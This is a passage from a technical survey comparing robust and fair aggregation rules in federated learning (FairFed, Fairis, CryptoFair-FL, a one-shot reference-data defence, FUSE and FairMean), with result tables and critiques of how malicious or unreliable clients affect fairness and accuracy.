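FairFed removed the attacker completely on Taiwan Credit. Trivedi and colleagues count this against it because the same rule could remove an honest client that serves a minority. Rance and Svoboda's examples showed that a model may never learn from a client whose updates the server always discards. A small weight at least allows slow learning over many rounds, though Trivedi and colleagues concede that a client with a weight of 0.005 contributes little to any one round. They also say that a client with zero weight cannot regain any, but FairFed updates its weights every round, so such a client could regain some if its score moved closer to the global one.

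Fairis can also penalize small clients for chance variation. Suppose a model approves 70% of qualified people in both groups, but a clinic has only ten qualified people from the smaller group. Even if the clinic has plenty of data on the larger group, its measured gap in approval rates will average about 0.12 by chance alone. Fairis will treat this gap as bias and reduce the clinic's weight.

### Accuracy and fairness with only honest clients

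Without an attacker, no rule was best on every dataset. The table shows accuracy and the equal opportunity gap for five clients that shared the whole model.

| Method | German Credit | Taiwan Credit | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each client alone | 62.1%, 0.272 | 63.8%, 0.373 | 73.6%, 0.342 |
| FedAvg | 73.2%, 0.098 | 73.3%, 0.161 | 80.4%, 0.209 |
| Equal weights | 68.8%, 0.252 | 68.2%, 0.304 | 77.9%, 0.194 |
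| FairFed ($\beta = 1$) | 73.2%, 0.098 | 61.2%, 0.190 | 81.0%, 0.150 |
| Fairis ($\eta = 1.01$) | 68.8%, 0.252 | 70.2%, 0.231 | 78.3%, 0.184 |
| Fairis-N ($\eta = 1.01$) | 73.2%, 0.098 | 71.9%, 0.087 | 80.3%, 0.221 |

Fairis was 2 to 4.5 points less accurate than FedAvg on all three datasets, and less fair on two of them. Most of this loss comes from ignoring the size of clients' datasets, since weighting all clients equally reduced accuracy as much or more. Fairis-N avoids most of it. On Taiwan Credit, Fairis-N had the smallest fairness gap in the table but was 1.4 points less accurate than FedAvg. Trivedi and colleagues overlook this result when they write that FedAvg had the smallest gap there. On Adult, FedAvg's gap varied so much between clients and runs that its standard deviation, 0.252, was larger than the gap itself.

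The German Credit results show how the scores can fail. The dataset has only 1,000 records, and each client's model fit its own training records perfectly. A model that makes no mistakes has no equal opportunity gap, so every client reported a gap of zero, although the models were unfair on new data. Fairis then gave all clients equal weights, and FairFed and Fairis-N behaved exactly like FedAvg. Scoring each model on records held out of training might avoid this, but small clients have few records to spare.

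With ten clients that shared only two layers, FairFed had the smallest gaps on Taiwan Credit and Adult, at 0.382 and 0.173. Fairis's gaps were 0.467 and 0.251, both larger than FedAvg's. Fairis had a smaller gap than FedAvg on German Credit (0.112 versus 0.144), but weighting clients equally gave exactly the same result, so the fairness scores did not contribute to the improvement.

### Absolute and relative scores

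Trivedi and colleagues describe a trade-off between absolute and relative scores. An absolute score does not depend on other clients, so an attacker cannot manipulate it by imitating them. However, it treats a gap of 0.5 the same way in every network, even though that gap is suspicious in a fair network and ordinary in an unfair one. A relative score adjusts to the network, but an attacker can manipulate it by imitating other clients.

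Both rules have the same critical point, the honest clients' average gap. If all clients have equal amounts of data, an attacker at exactly that point gets an equal share of the weight under Fairis and a growing share under FairFed. In the earlier example, where the honest gaps were 0.10 and 0.85, an attacker with a gap of 0.475 would hold a third of the weight under Fairis and eventually all of it under FairFed. Fairis is therefore safer against this attacker, but it does not reduce the attacker's influence below that of an average client. Trivedi and colleagues leave open how to design a rule that works in an unfair network and that attackers cannot exploit.

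### Trusting the reported scores

All the guarantees assume that the attacker reports its gap honestly. Trivedi and colleagues let the attacker control how it trains but not what it reports, which is a strange restriction because the same computer does both. In the earlier example, an attacker with a gap of 0.85 could report zero and get 39% of the weight instead of 9%, more than either honest client would get. The bound on its influence would then depend on the false score. Trivedi and colleagues call this the sharpest limitation of their work.

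Authenticating the reports would not help, because it proves only who sent a score. The server could test the clients' models itself, as in GuardFed, but it would need reference data. Otherwise, clients would have to prove that they had computed their scores correctly.

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (Ali, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) proposes a partial solution called CryptoFair-FL. Each client counts its positive and negative predictions for each group, adds random noise to the four counts and encrypts them. The server can add up the encrypted counts without reading them. Enough clients must then cooperate to decrypt the totals, which the server uses to calculate the demographic parity gap for the whole population.

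In a test with intensive care records split among 30 simulated hospitals, adjusting the training based on this gap reduced the gap from 0.231 to 0.031, while accuracy fell from 82.3% to 81.1%. The check took about three minutes with 100 clients, compared with 25 hours for a simpler encrypted method.

But CryptoFair-FL only requires each client to prove that its counts lie in a possible range, such as between zero and its number of patients, not that they are true. Suppose ten hospitals each have 100 men and 100 women, and a model gives positive predictions to 60% of the men and 40% of the women. If one hospital falsely reported positive predictions for all its women and none of its men, the gap would appear to be 0.08 instead of 0.20, and every count would pass the range check. Ali and colleagues also assume that most clients are honest and that the coordinator is partly trustworthy. Since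 the server receives only totals, the method cannot identify biased clients or supply the individual scores that Fairis needs.

*ZKP-FedEval* (2025) comes closer to what Fairis needs. When clients evaluate a model, it uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. However, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a valid proof can rest on forged data, so they recommend testing on fresh data that the model's provider could not have prepared for. In federated learning, someone other than the client would have to supply that data, which brings back the need for reference data.

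*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) estimates the demographic parity gap from several auditors' reports and, like Fairis, gives suspect sources less weight instead of excluding them. It compares each new report with the same auditor's earlier ones and gives it the weight $1/(1+s)^2$, where $s$ is a score for how suspicious the report looks. That weight never changes, so an auditor cannot increase the influence of a false report by building up trust later. But an auditor's first report always gets full weight, and an auditor that lied consistently from the beginning might never look suspicious.

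### Fair clients and an unfair population

Honest, accurate scores can still hide severe unfairness when clients serve different groups. FLEA's disbalance measure addresses this problem. Suppose a model approves all 100 qualified applicants at one bank, 99 of them women, and rejects all 100 at another, 99 of them men. Each bank reports a gap of zero between women and men, but the gap across both banks is 0.98. A shared model could behave this way if it relied on something that differs between the banks' customers, such as postcode.

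Conversely, a model can be unfair at every client but fair overall. *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Hamman and Dutta, 2023) gives the example of a model that approves only men at one bank and only women at another. If men and women are each split evenly between the banks, the model is completely unfair at each bank, yet both groups have the same approval rate overall. Fairis would penalise both clients even though their biases cancel out.

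Hamman and Dutta measure unfairness by how much a prediction $\hat Y$ reveals about a person's group $Z$, either in the whole population or once the client $S$ is known. They split the two quantities as follows:

$$\underbrace{I(Z;\hat Y)}_{\text{population}} = \text{unique} + \text{redundant}, \qquad \underbrace{I(Z;\hat Y \mid S)}_{\text{within clients}} = \text{unique} + \text{masked}$$

Unique disparity appears both within clients and across the whole population, as when every bank approves only men. Redundant disparity arises when differences between clients coincide with differences between groups, as in the two banks with opposite customers. Masked disparity appears within clients but cancels out across them. Hamman and Dutta prove that making every client fair cannot remove redundant disparity, and making the population fair cannot remove masked disparity. *LoGoFair* (2025) also notes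 that neither kind of fairness implies the other when clients' data differ, and adjusts a trained model to achieve both.

Experiments show the same problem. When each of the 30 simulated hospitals enforced fairness only on its own data, the gap for all patients fell from 0.231 to 0.142, while Ali and colleagues reduced it to 0.031 by measuring it across the network. Ezzeldin and colleagues found that reweighting census records separately within each US state slightly widened the national equal opportunity gap, from 0.062 to 0.066, while adding FairFed narrowed it to 0.050.

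Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that Fairis cannot detect such a gap and say the same of FairFed. This is true of their version of FairFed, which averages the clients' scores, but the original calculates the gap from all clients' data combined. Its server would detect the 0.98 gap in the two-bank example but could not correct it through the weights, because both banks would be equally far from the global score and neither weight would change.

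## A one-shot defence for when most clients are unreliable

Fairis relies on clients to report their own fairness gaps, and it can adjust their weights over many rounds. The defence that Wu and colleagues proposed in 2026 also weights clients, but its server measures unfairness on trusted records and sets the weights only once. In their tests, it kept the fairness gap small even when three of five clients were unreliable. It was also the least accurate method in every comparison, so the results measure how much accuracy a defender loses in exchange for fairness.

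### Learning from a single message

In one-shot learning, each client contacts the server once. It sends either a fully trained model or, as here, a proxy dataset of artificial or processed records that stand in for its own data. Amato, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards One-shot Federated Learning*, explain that this is appealing because ordinary training with $m$ clients and $n$ rounds sends on the order of $mn$ updates, each of which may leak private information. They add that one-shot models often perform worse when clients' data differ, and that protecting them against poisoning remains a challenge. A server that accepts a bad contribution can't dilute it with honest updates in later rounds.

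The server asks every client for a *fair* proxy dataset, meaning that a model trained on it must be fair enough on the client's real data. *Using Synthetic Data to Mitigate Unfairness and Preserve Privacy* (Wu, Curtis and Robinson, 2024) describes how a client can make one. In the paper's experiments, the client starts with a copy of its records, keeps each person's group and outcome, and alters the other features until a model trained on the copy is accurate and fair on the original records.

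An unreliable client is one that sends biased proxy data. It may be malicious, careless or short of computing power. To guard against such clients, the server holds trusted records from each client, equal to 0.5% of that client's data.

### How the server sets the weights

Let $w_c$ be the weight of client $c$. Each record has features $a_i$ (including the group), an outcome $y_i$ of 1 or −1, and a group $s_i$ of 0 or 1. For any set of weights, the server trains a model on the proxy data:

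$$\theta(w) = \arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_c w_c \sum_{i \in \text{proxy}_c} \log\!\big(1 + e^{-y_i a_i^\top \theta}\big) + \text{a small penalty on large } \theta$$

It then looks for the weights whose model does best on the $N_R$ reference records:

$$\min_w\ L_{\text{ref}}(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,C(w)^2, \qquad C(w) = \frac{1}{N_R}\sum_c w_c \sum_{i \in \text{ref}_c}(s_i - \bar s)\,a_i^\top\theta(w)$$

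The weights must be non-negative and add up to 1. $L_{\text{ref}}$ is the model's weighted loss on the reference records, and $\bar s$ is the average of $s_i$ over them. $C$ measures how strongly the model's scores vary with group membership, and $\rho$ sets how heavily the server penalises that variation. For equal opportunity, $C$ includes only people with the positive outcome.

This is a bilevel problem, because one optimisation sits inside another. The server solves it as follows:

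1. It gives all clients equal weight and trains a model.
2. It works out how the model would shift if each client's weight rose slightly, and whether that would raise or lower the total. This takes one system of linear equations, so the server need not retrain for each client.
3. It adjusts the weights accordingly. If some are now negative or the sum is wrong, it subtracts the same amount from every weight and sets any negative result to zero. For example, 0.30, 0.28, 0.27, 0.25 and −0.05 become 0.275, 0.255, 0.245, 0.225 and 0.
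4. It repeats this 2,000 times while raising $\rho$ from 10 to 10,000, then trains the final model and sends it out.

Unlike Fairis, this procedure can exclude a client completely. In a simplified test where all reliable clients sent identical data, every unreliable client ended with a weight of zero and the reliable clients had equal weights.

The server penalises $C$ because the demographic parity gap is hard to optimise, but a small $C$ does not guarantee a small gap. Suppose a model approves anyone with a positive score. Four people in group A score 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four in group B score −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both groups average zero, so $C$ is zero, yet the model approves 75% of A and 25% of B. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) traces such failures to people whose scores are far from the cut-off.

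### Two rivals that look only at loss

Wu and colleagues compare their defence with FedASL and FedNolowe, which weight clients by training loss and ignore fairness. Both were designed for many rounds, so the researchers adapted them by training one model on each client's proxy data and averaging the models once.

In *Computationally Efficient Auto-Weighted Aggregation for Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Talukder and Islam (2022) designed FedASL to suppress clients with corrupted data. It favours clients whose loss $L_k$ is close to the median loss $M$. With $\sigma$ as the standard deviation of the losses, each client's weight is proportional to $1/d_k$, where

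$$d_k = \begin{cases}\beta\sigma & \text{if } |L_k - M| \le \alpha\sigma\\ |L_k - M| & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Wu and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$. If three unreliable clients share one loss and two reliable clients share another, the median is the unreliable clients' loss, and the reliable clients are about $2\sigma$ away from it. The formula then gives each unreliable client a weight of 0.31 and each reliable one 0.03, almost exactly what Wu and colleagues measured. FedASL therefore gives 94% of the weight to the unreliable clients, who make up 60% of the total.

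FedNolowe, from Le, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *FedNolowe*, gives client $k$ of $K$ the weight

$$\frac{1}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{L_k}{\sum_j L_j}\right)$$

These weights stay close to equal. If one of five clients has twice the loss of each of the others, it still gets a weight of 0.167, while the others get 0.208 each. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot suppress every client with a high loss.

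FedNolowe did give the reliable clients slightly more weight in the simplified test, because the artificial records were easier to predict, not because those clients were fair. Losses inferred from the weights with 60% unreliable clients were about three times as high on the unreliable clients' data as on the fair proxy data in a test on law students' records, but only slightly higher in a test on Dutch census records. An attacker could make biased records easy to predict too.

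### What fairness costs in accuracy

The main experiments use two datasets. Law School covers 20,798 US law students, with race as the sensitive attribute, and is used to predict who passes the bar exam. The Dutch census data cover 60,420 people, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and are used to predict who has a prestigious occupation. Wu and colleagues split each dataset evenly and at random among five clients, made one, two or three of them unreliable, and averaged the results over five runs. They tested the models only on the reliable clients' data. "Plain pooling" trains one model on all the proxy data with no defence.

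Each cell gives accuracy, then the fairness gap, measured by demographic parity in the first six rows and by equal opportunity in the last three.

| Dataset and measure | Unreliable clients | Plain pooling | Wu and colleagues | FedASL | FedNolowe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law School, parity | 20% | 88.2%, 0.147 | 84.5%, 0.037 | 85.2%, 0.040 | 86.6%, 0.087 |
| | 40% | 88.5%, 0.225 | 85.1%, 0.038 | 85.8%, 0.057 | 87.9%, 0.153 |
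| | 60% | 88.6%, 0.313 | 84.7%, 0.040 | 87.9%, 0.495 | 88.2%, 0.257 |
| Dutch, parity | 20% | 77.2%, 0.080 | 76.9%, 0.052 | 77.1%, 0.061 | 77.3%, 0.079 |
| | 40% | 77.6%, 0.112 | 77.0%, 0.053 | 77.4%, 0.090 | 77.8%, 0.111 |
| | 60% | 77.8%, 0.139 | 76.8%, 0.044 | 78.6%, 0.209 | 78.1%, 0.138 |
| Law School, opportunity | 20% | 88.6%, 0.113 | 81.3%, 0.012 | 82.5%, 0.015 | 85.2%, 0.043 |
| | 40% | 88.7%, 0.160 | 81.8%, 0.017 | 83.9%, 0.019 | 87.6%, 0.105 |
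| | 60% | 88.6%, 0.221 | 81.5%, 0.026 | 87.9%, 0.374 | 88.2%, 0.177 |

The defence has the smallest parity gap and the lowest accuracy in all nine rows. On Law School with 60% of clients unreliable, it makes about 32 more wrong predictions per 1,000 students than FedASL and 35 more than FedNolowe, but its parity gap is a twelfth of FedASL's and a sixth of FedNolowe's. In that setting, FedASL did worse than no defence.

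The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the defence loses for each 0.1 reduction in the parity gap, compared with each alternative.

| Dataset | Unreliable clients | Against plain pooling | Against FedASL | Against FedNolowe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law School | 20% | 3.4 | 24 | 4.1 |
| Law School | 60% | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Dutch | 20% | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Dutch | 60% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

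With one unreliable client, FedASL is nearly as fair as the defence and slightly more accurate, so the defence is hardly worth using. The figure of 24 comes from a difference of only 0.003 in the gap, which could be chance, since the researchers don't report how much results varied between runs. The case for the defence rests on the rows where most clients are unreliable.

Wu and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small. That is reasonable for the Dutch data, where the loss never exceeds two points and each 0.1 reduction in the fairness gap lowers accuracy by about one point compared with plain pooling. But for equal opportunity on Law School, the defence is about seven points less accurate than plain pooling at every level.

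### A model that passes everyone

A more basic problem with the Law School results is that a model that predicts everyone passes would beat all of them in the table. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) reports that about eight students in that dataset pass for every one who fails, so such a model would be 89% accurate, with no gap on either measure.

Any model less accurate than the one that passes everyone must predict failure for some students who in fact pass. At 84.7% accuracy, the defence must make this mistake for at least 4% of all students. That would fit levelling down, with the gap shrinking because more white students are predicted to fail, but Wu and colleagues do not report each group's rates.

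They also don't report what share of people each method gives a positive prediction. Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking individuals*, warn that fairness methods can change this share drastically. On the Adult data, one method gave a positive prediction to 0.5% of people and another to 39.3%, when the true share was 23.9%. They argue that comparing the accuracy of two such models is misleading.

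In the Law School data, 92.1% of white students and 72.3% of the others passed, so a model that made no mistakes would have a parity gap of 0.198. The defence's gap is only 0.040, so it must misclassify some students. FedASL's gap of 0.495 is much larger than the real difference.

### The strict target costs more than the unreliable clients

Most of the accuracy lost on the Law School dataset probably has little to do with unreliable clients. Wu and colleagues (2024) trained on fair proxy data from two reliable clients and varied the fairness penalty.

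| Law School model | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| All clients reliable, no penalty | 88.5% | 0.438 |
| All clients reliable, mild penalty | 88.0% | 0.090 |
| All clients reliable, strongest penalty | 84.2% | 0.040 |
| The 2026 defence, 60% of clients unreliable | 84.7% | 0.040 |

The last two rows are almost the same. The experiments used different numbers of clients, so the match is only approximate, but it suggests that the defence removed the unreliable clients' influence with almost no loss of accuracy, and that the drop in accuracy came from the very strict fairness target. The mild penalty reduced the gap by 0.35 and lowered accuracy by half a point. Removing the last 0.05 lowered accuracy by nearly four points. The trade-off steepens in the same way along the Pareto front without any attacker.

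### Why an unreliable majority does not defeat it

FLEA and the median need a clean majority because they compare clients with one another. A server with reference data can compare each client with something it trusts. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, used this idea for accuracy and needed no assumption about how many sources were corrupted. They choose weights $\alpha_i$ for sources with $m_i$ records each by minimising

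$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, d_i + \lambda\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{\alpha_i^2}{m_i}}$$

where $d_i$ is the discrepancy between source $i$ and the reference data. The first term favours sources that resemble the reference data, and the second favours spreading the weight over many records. The second term shows what an unreliable majority still costs. If the server relies on two of five equal clients instead of all five, this term grows by a factor of $\sqrt{5/2}$, or about 1.6, because there is less data to learn from.

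Their method would fail in Wu and colleagues' experiments, though. The unreliable clients there send their genuine records, which resemble the reference data more than the reliable clients' altered records do, so a test of whether data look real would favour the unreliable clients.

The fairness penalty is therefore essential, because a server that checks only accuracy can pick the biased clients even when its own data is perfectly trustworthy. Without the penalty ($\rho = 0$), the server's models were about as unfair as those from plain pooling. In one case, Law School with 60% unreliable clients, the equal opportunity gap was larger than with pooling (0.315 compared with 0.221).

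The defence still needs some reliable clients. Weights can only combine what the clients send, so if every proxy dataset is biased in the same direction, no choice of weights is likely to produce a fair model.

It also needs little reference data. On Law School, 0.5% of the training records comes to about 17 per client, or 83 in total, of which about 13 are from people who are not white. So few are enough because the server uses them only to set five weights, whereas training a fair model would take far more.

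### No attack was designed to beat it

Wu and colleagues discuss malicious clients but did not test any crafted attack. Their unreliable clients were those whose own data produced the most unfair models, and these clients sent that data unaltered. None of them swapped people's groups, falsified outcomes or adapted to get past the server's test.

Such an attacker could look for a model with a small $C$ and a large gap, as in the example with eight people. It could also widen a gap that the server does not penalise, because each experiment penalised only one measure. The small reference set would help the attacker, since a model can look fair on 13 people and be unfair to the rest. However, an attacker that sends only one message cannot watch the global model and adjust its attack from round to round.

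The random split also means that no client held unusual data, so these experiments would not reveal a problem that the weights could create in a real network. The server multiplies each client's reference records by the same weight as its proxy data, so when a client's weight falls to zero, its trusted records drop out of the fairness test too. If the only clinic that serves a minority lacks the computing power to make fair proxy data, the server could exclude it, and the fairness test would then miss any harm to its patients.

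Wu and colleagues acknowledge that reference data may not be available in every setting. They do not explain how the server would obtain trusted records from a client it does not trust.

### Who chooses the exchange rate

The defence has three settings that determine how much accuracy to give up. The limit $\epsilon$ sets the maximum acceptable unfairness, the penalty $\rho$ enforces that limit in practice, and $\nu$ divides the penalty between demographic parity and equal opportunity. Wu and colleagues do not say who should choose these settings. Since the optimisation runs on the server, the server's operator chooses them by default.

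The limit $\epsilon$ also affects the clients, because the definition of a fair proxy dataset uses it too. They need to know the limit before they prepare their data, and with only one round they cannot revise the data if the resulting model is less accurate than they hoped.

The 2026 results offer little help with the decision because they cover only two settings, no penalty and a penalty schedule that ends at 10,000. A hospital network willing to accept a gap of 0.09 to keep three more points of accuracy could not tell from them whether the defence can achieve this trade-off when most clients are unreliable.

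## The same conflict when fairness means equal performance across clients

The defences described so far aim to treat demographic groups alike. Much research on federated learning instead pursues client-level fairness, meaning similar performance for every client, and this conflicts with robustness more directly. Methods for achieving it often enlarge the updates of clients that the model serves badly, but many robust rules treat large updates as a sign of attack.

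### When client-level and group fairness coincide

Suppose ten hospitals each have 90% majority and 10% minority patients, and a model is correct for 95% of majority patients and 45% of minority patients. It is 90% accurate at every hospital, so it is fair across clients even though its accuracy differs by 50 points between the groups. If the two groups attended separate hospitals, the same model would be 95% accurate at the majority's hospitals and 45% at the minority's. Raising accuracy at the worst hospital would then raise it for minority patients.

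Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, work out when the two goals coincide. They study minimax fairness, which seeks the model whose highest loss is as low as possible. The highest loss can be taken over groups or over clients. If people in the same group have similar data at every client, the loss of model $h$ at client $k$ is a weighted average of the groups' losses:

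$$r_k(h) = \sum_a p(a \mid k)\, r_a(h)$$

Here $p(a \mid k)$ is group $a$'s share of client $k$'s data. Protecting the worst client therefore means protecting the worst mix of groups that the clients' data can form. Papadaki and colleagues prove that this also protects the worst group if those mixes include one that solving the group problem would produce. That condition holds if every group has a client with data on that group alone.

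They tested this with 40 honest clients on census records and images. Agnostic federated learning, which minimises the worst client's loss, matched their own group-fair method only when each client held data from a single group. An algorithm for q-fair learning, a softer way of favouring badly served clients, often helped the worst group more when clients held data from several groups, but it never reached minimax group fairness. Their own method did, though it relies on clients to report their loss for each group, so a malicious client could lie, as with Fairis.

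### Why q-fair learning is easy to attack

If $F_i(w)$ is the loss of model $w$ on client $i$'s data and there are $m$ clients, q-fair learning minimises

$$\frac{1}{(q+1)\,m}\,\sum_i F_i(w)^{q+1}$$

where $q$ is zero or more. In practice, each client multiplies its ordinary update $\Delta_i$ by $F_i^q$. With $q = 0$, all clients count equally. With $q = 1$, a client whose loss is 2 counts four times as much as one whose loss is 0.5, and with $q = 2$ it counts sixteen times as much.

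False labels also produce a high loss, so a malicious client can gain extra weight just by having bad data. *Ditto* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2020) measured this with tilted empirical risk minimisation, a related method that favours high-loss clients. When a fifth of the clients trained on false labels for clothing images, the method's accuracy on honest clients' data fell from 90.9% to 75.1%. With ordinary training, accuracy fell only from 91.1% to 89.7%. The tilted method did even worse under attack when it was set to favour high-loss clients more strongly.

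Rejecting the largest updates does not solve the problem. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, consider a server that receives only the product $F_i^q \Delta_i$ from each client. For any positive number $\lambda$,

$$(\lambda F_i)^q\,(\lambda^{-q}\Delta_i) = F_i^q\,\Delta_i$$

With $q = 1$, an honest client with a loss of 2 and an update of length 1 can send the same message as a malicious client that has a loss of 0.5 and stretches its update to length 4. The server therefore cannot tell the two clients apart by the size of the message. Clients could report their losses separately, but this would reveal more about their data, and malicious clients could report false losses.

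### How FUSE tests an update

FUSE examines an update's composition as well as its size. It assumes that clients differ only in their mix of classes. One client may have more photos of cats and another more photos of trucks, but photos of cats look alike across clients. An honest client's update is then roughly an average of the updates that each class alone would produce, weighted by each class's share of the client's data. Multiplying the update by $F_i^q$ changes its length but not the relative weights of the classes.

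In each round, the server does the following:

1. It takes a small set of trusted examples, 20 per class in the main experiments. For each class $c$, it computes the update $g_c$ that those examples alone would produce, and the model's loss on them.
2. It decomposes each client's message $v_i$ by finding the coefficients $a_c \ge 0$ for which $\sum_c a_c g_c$ comes closest to $v_i$.
3. It adds up the coefficients to test the message's scale. For an honest client, the sum should be close to $F_i^q$. The server rejects clients whose sum is more than 2.5 times the median.
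4. It measures what share of the message the coefficients fail to reproduce, which tests the message's structure:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert v_i - \sum_c a_c g_c\rVert^2}{\lVert v_i\rVert^2}$$

5. The server has a fixed number of rejections per round, which it sets to the number of malicious clients it expects. It uses any left over from the scale test on the clients with the highest $D_i$.
6. It estimates the remaining clients' losses from their class mixes and uses these to shorten the combined step, since fairness weights could otherwise make it too long.

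For example, suppose $q = 1$ and there are two classes, whose updates are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and whose losses are 1 and 3. A client with equal amounts of both classes has a loss of 2 and sends 2 × (0.5, 0.5) = (1, 1). The coefficients 1 and 1 reproduce this message exactly and add up to the client's loss. If the median sum is 2, an attacker that sends (5, 5) fails the scale test because its sum of 10 exceeds the limit of 5. An attacker that sends (−1, −1) passes the scale test but fails the structure test because no combination with non-negative coefficients reproduces any of its message.

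BOBA, the rule for clients with different mixes of classes, uses a similar decomposition but requires the coefficients to add up to 1. That requirement suits ordinary updates but not q-fair ones. For the honest message (1, 1), the best coefficients that add up to 1 are 0.5 and 0.5, which leave a quarter of the message unexplained. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, fairness weights raised the median unexplained share under BOBA's requirement from 0.19 to 1.08, while the share under FUSE stayed at 0.18. The effect was much smaller on the other three datasets, where losses were closer to 1.

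On MNIST, the sum of the coefficients had a correlation of 0.94 with $F_i^q$ over a whole training run. Part of this correlation probably arises because all clients' losses fall together as the model improves. The scale test, however, compares clients within one round. In a separate check of 100 honest clients at a single point in training, the correlation between the logarithms of the two quantities was only 0.61.

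### Which clients the defences reject

Sun and colleagues compared FUSE with BOBA and with H-nobs, a 2023 defence that rejects the longest updates. They used three image datasets and AGNews, a set of news articles. Each round included ten honest clients, plus four malicious ones in the tests with attacks. The table gives the share of submissions that each defence rejected, averaged over seven attacks. In each cell, the first figure is for the 20% of honest clients with the highest losses, and the second is for malicious clients.

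| Dataset | H-nobs | BOBA | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35.0%, 63.3% | 0.3%, 27.1% | 0.2%, 98.7% |
| MNIST | 35.7%, 61.1% | 5.6%, 36.8% | 1.7%, 96.1% |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 24.0%, 66.1% | 0.0%, 14.3% | 0.0%, 99.8% |
| AGNews | 22.2%, 68.6% | 0.0%, 29.7% | 9.7%, 85.7% |

H-nobs often rejects the clients that q-fair learning is meant to help. It does worst when malicious updates have small norms, because it then rejects honest clients instead. Under the attack it handled worst on MNIST, it rejected 92% of the honest submissions with the highest loss. BOBA accepts most honest clients but also most malicious ones.

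FUSE's averages on AGNews include one complete failure. FUSE rejected every malicious submission under six of the seven attacks, but none under "Little Is Enough", which hides malicious updates within the normal variation of honest ones. Under that attack, it instead rejected 68% of the highest-loss honest submissions. Sun and colleagues point out that this was also the mildest attack, lowering accuracy by only 3.7 points.

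The table covers only the first 300 rounds, when clients' losses are still similar. Over the full 1,000 to 2,000 rounds of training, the highest-loss honest clients lost about 5% of their combined fairness weight on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.2% in the first 300.

FUSE was also given the exact number of malicious clients, which a real server would not have. When Sun and colleagues set this number to four but included no attackers, FUSE rejected four of the ten honest clients in every round. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on CIFAR-10, barely changed on MNIST and rose slightly on EMNIST. But the fairness weight of the fifth of clients with the highest losses fell by between 21% and 47%. As in the OR example, overall accuracy gave little sign that the server was excluding honest clients.

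The researchers also tried a threshold that adapts to how much the clients' scores vary. Without an attack, it rejected only 3% to 6% of honest submissions instead of 40%. But under attack, it caught only 71% to 79% of malicious submissions, compared with 88% to 97% for the fixed threshold.

FUSE could also reject honest clients whose examples of a class look different from the trusted ones. It rejected at most 2% of honest submissions when the researchers rotated, recoloured or corrupted some clients' images, but differences between populations may be harder to handle. If a disease looks different in one hospital's patients, that hospital's honest update may not match any mix of the trusted classes.

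### What FUSE gains and loses in accuracy

The next table compares FUSE's accuracy with the best accuracy among seven other methods, including Krum and FLTrust. The "worst attack" in each run is whichever of the seven attacks did the most damage to the method.

| Dataset | No attack | Worst attack | Worst attack, worst-served tenth of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.3% vs 81.9% | 73.9% vs 43.8% | 63.6% vs 30.5% |
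| MNIST | 93.8% vs 96.4% | 92.4% vs 88.5% | 87.1% vs 79.6% |
| EMNIST | 79.1% vs 80.3% | 78.3% vs 61.2% | 70.0% vs 50.2% |
| AGNews | 82.3% vs 83.9% | 77.8% vs 64.4% | 63.8% vs 48.2% |

FUSE's advantage under the worst attack ranges from 3.9 to 30.1 points. The AGNews figure slightly overstates the advantage because it excludes one of the five runs, which did not finish training under one of the attacks.

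Without an attack, FUSE was 1.2 to 2.6 points less accurate than the best alternative on three of the four datasets. Sun and colleagues describe this loss as a trade-off for better protection, but the server rejected no clients in these runs, so the loss did not come from excluding honest ones. Compared with q-fair learning without a defence, FUSE lost accuracy only on MNIST, by 1.1 points, and gained 15 points on EMNIST because its shorter steps made training more stable. The 2.6-point drop on CIFAR-10 when the server expected attackers but there were none is a better measure of how much protection reduces accuracy.

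An attacker that knows both tests can pass them by sending a plausible mix of the trusted class updates with a plausible sum. On CIFAR-10, this adaptive attack reduced final accuracy from 82.4% to 65.6%. The damage was worse earlier in training, when accuracy was 21% with the attack and 54% without it. Changing the thresholds would not fix this, because the attacker's message can fit the trusted classes better than an honest one does.

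A second attack exploited the parameters that FUSE does not check. On the image datasets, FUSE checks only the model's final layer, which on CIFAR-10 has 5,130 of about 11 million parameters. When malicious clients sent normal values for this layer and reversed the others, training collapsed on all three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, training collapsed even when FUSE checked every parameter.

### Capping the extra weight

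Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *FairMean*, reject nobody and instead limit how much extra weight a client can gain from a high loss. They also study client-level fairness, which they measure only across clients with correct labels. A client with loss $z$ multiplies its update by

$$1 + \kappa\,\frac{z}{z+\tau}$$

This weight rises with the loss but never exceeds $1 + \kappa$. A client gets half of the maximum extra weight when its loss equals $\tau$. With $\kappa = \tau = 1$, a loss of 9 gives a weight of 1.9, whereas q-fair learning with $q = 1$ would give 9.

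Zheng and colleagues bound the error that false labels can add to the server's step in each round. If $\delta$ is the share of clients with false labels, the error is at most

$$\delta\,\big[(1+\kappa)A + 2\kappa G\big]$$

where $A$ limits how far a poisoned client's unweighted update direction can be from the honest average, and $G$ limits the size of honest clients' unweighted updates. A larger $\kappa$ favours badly served clients more but also raises the bound, so stronger fairness leaves more room for an attack.

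They tested FairMean on CIFAR-10 with ten clients that held very different data. In the attacks, two clients had false labels, which were either random or made by swapping fixed pairs of classes. Each cell gives the average accuracy across the clients with correct labels, then the lowest accuracy among them.

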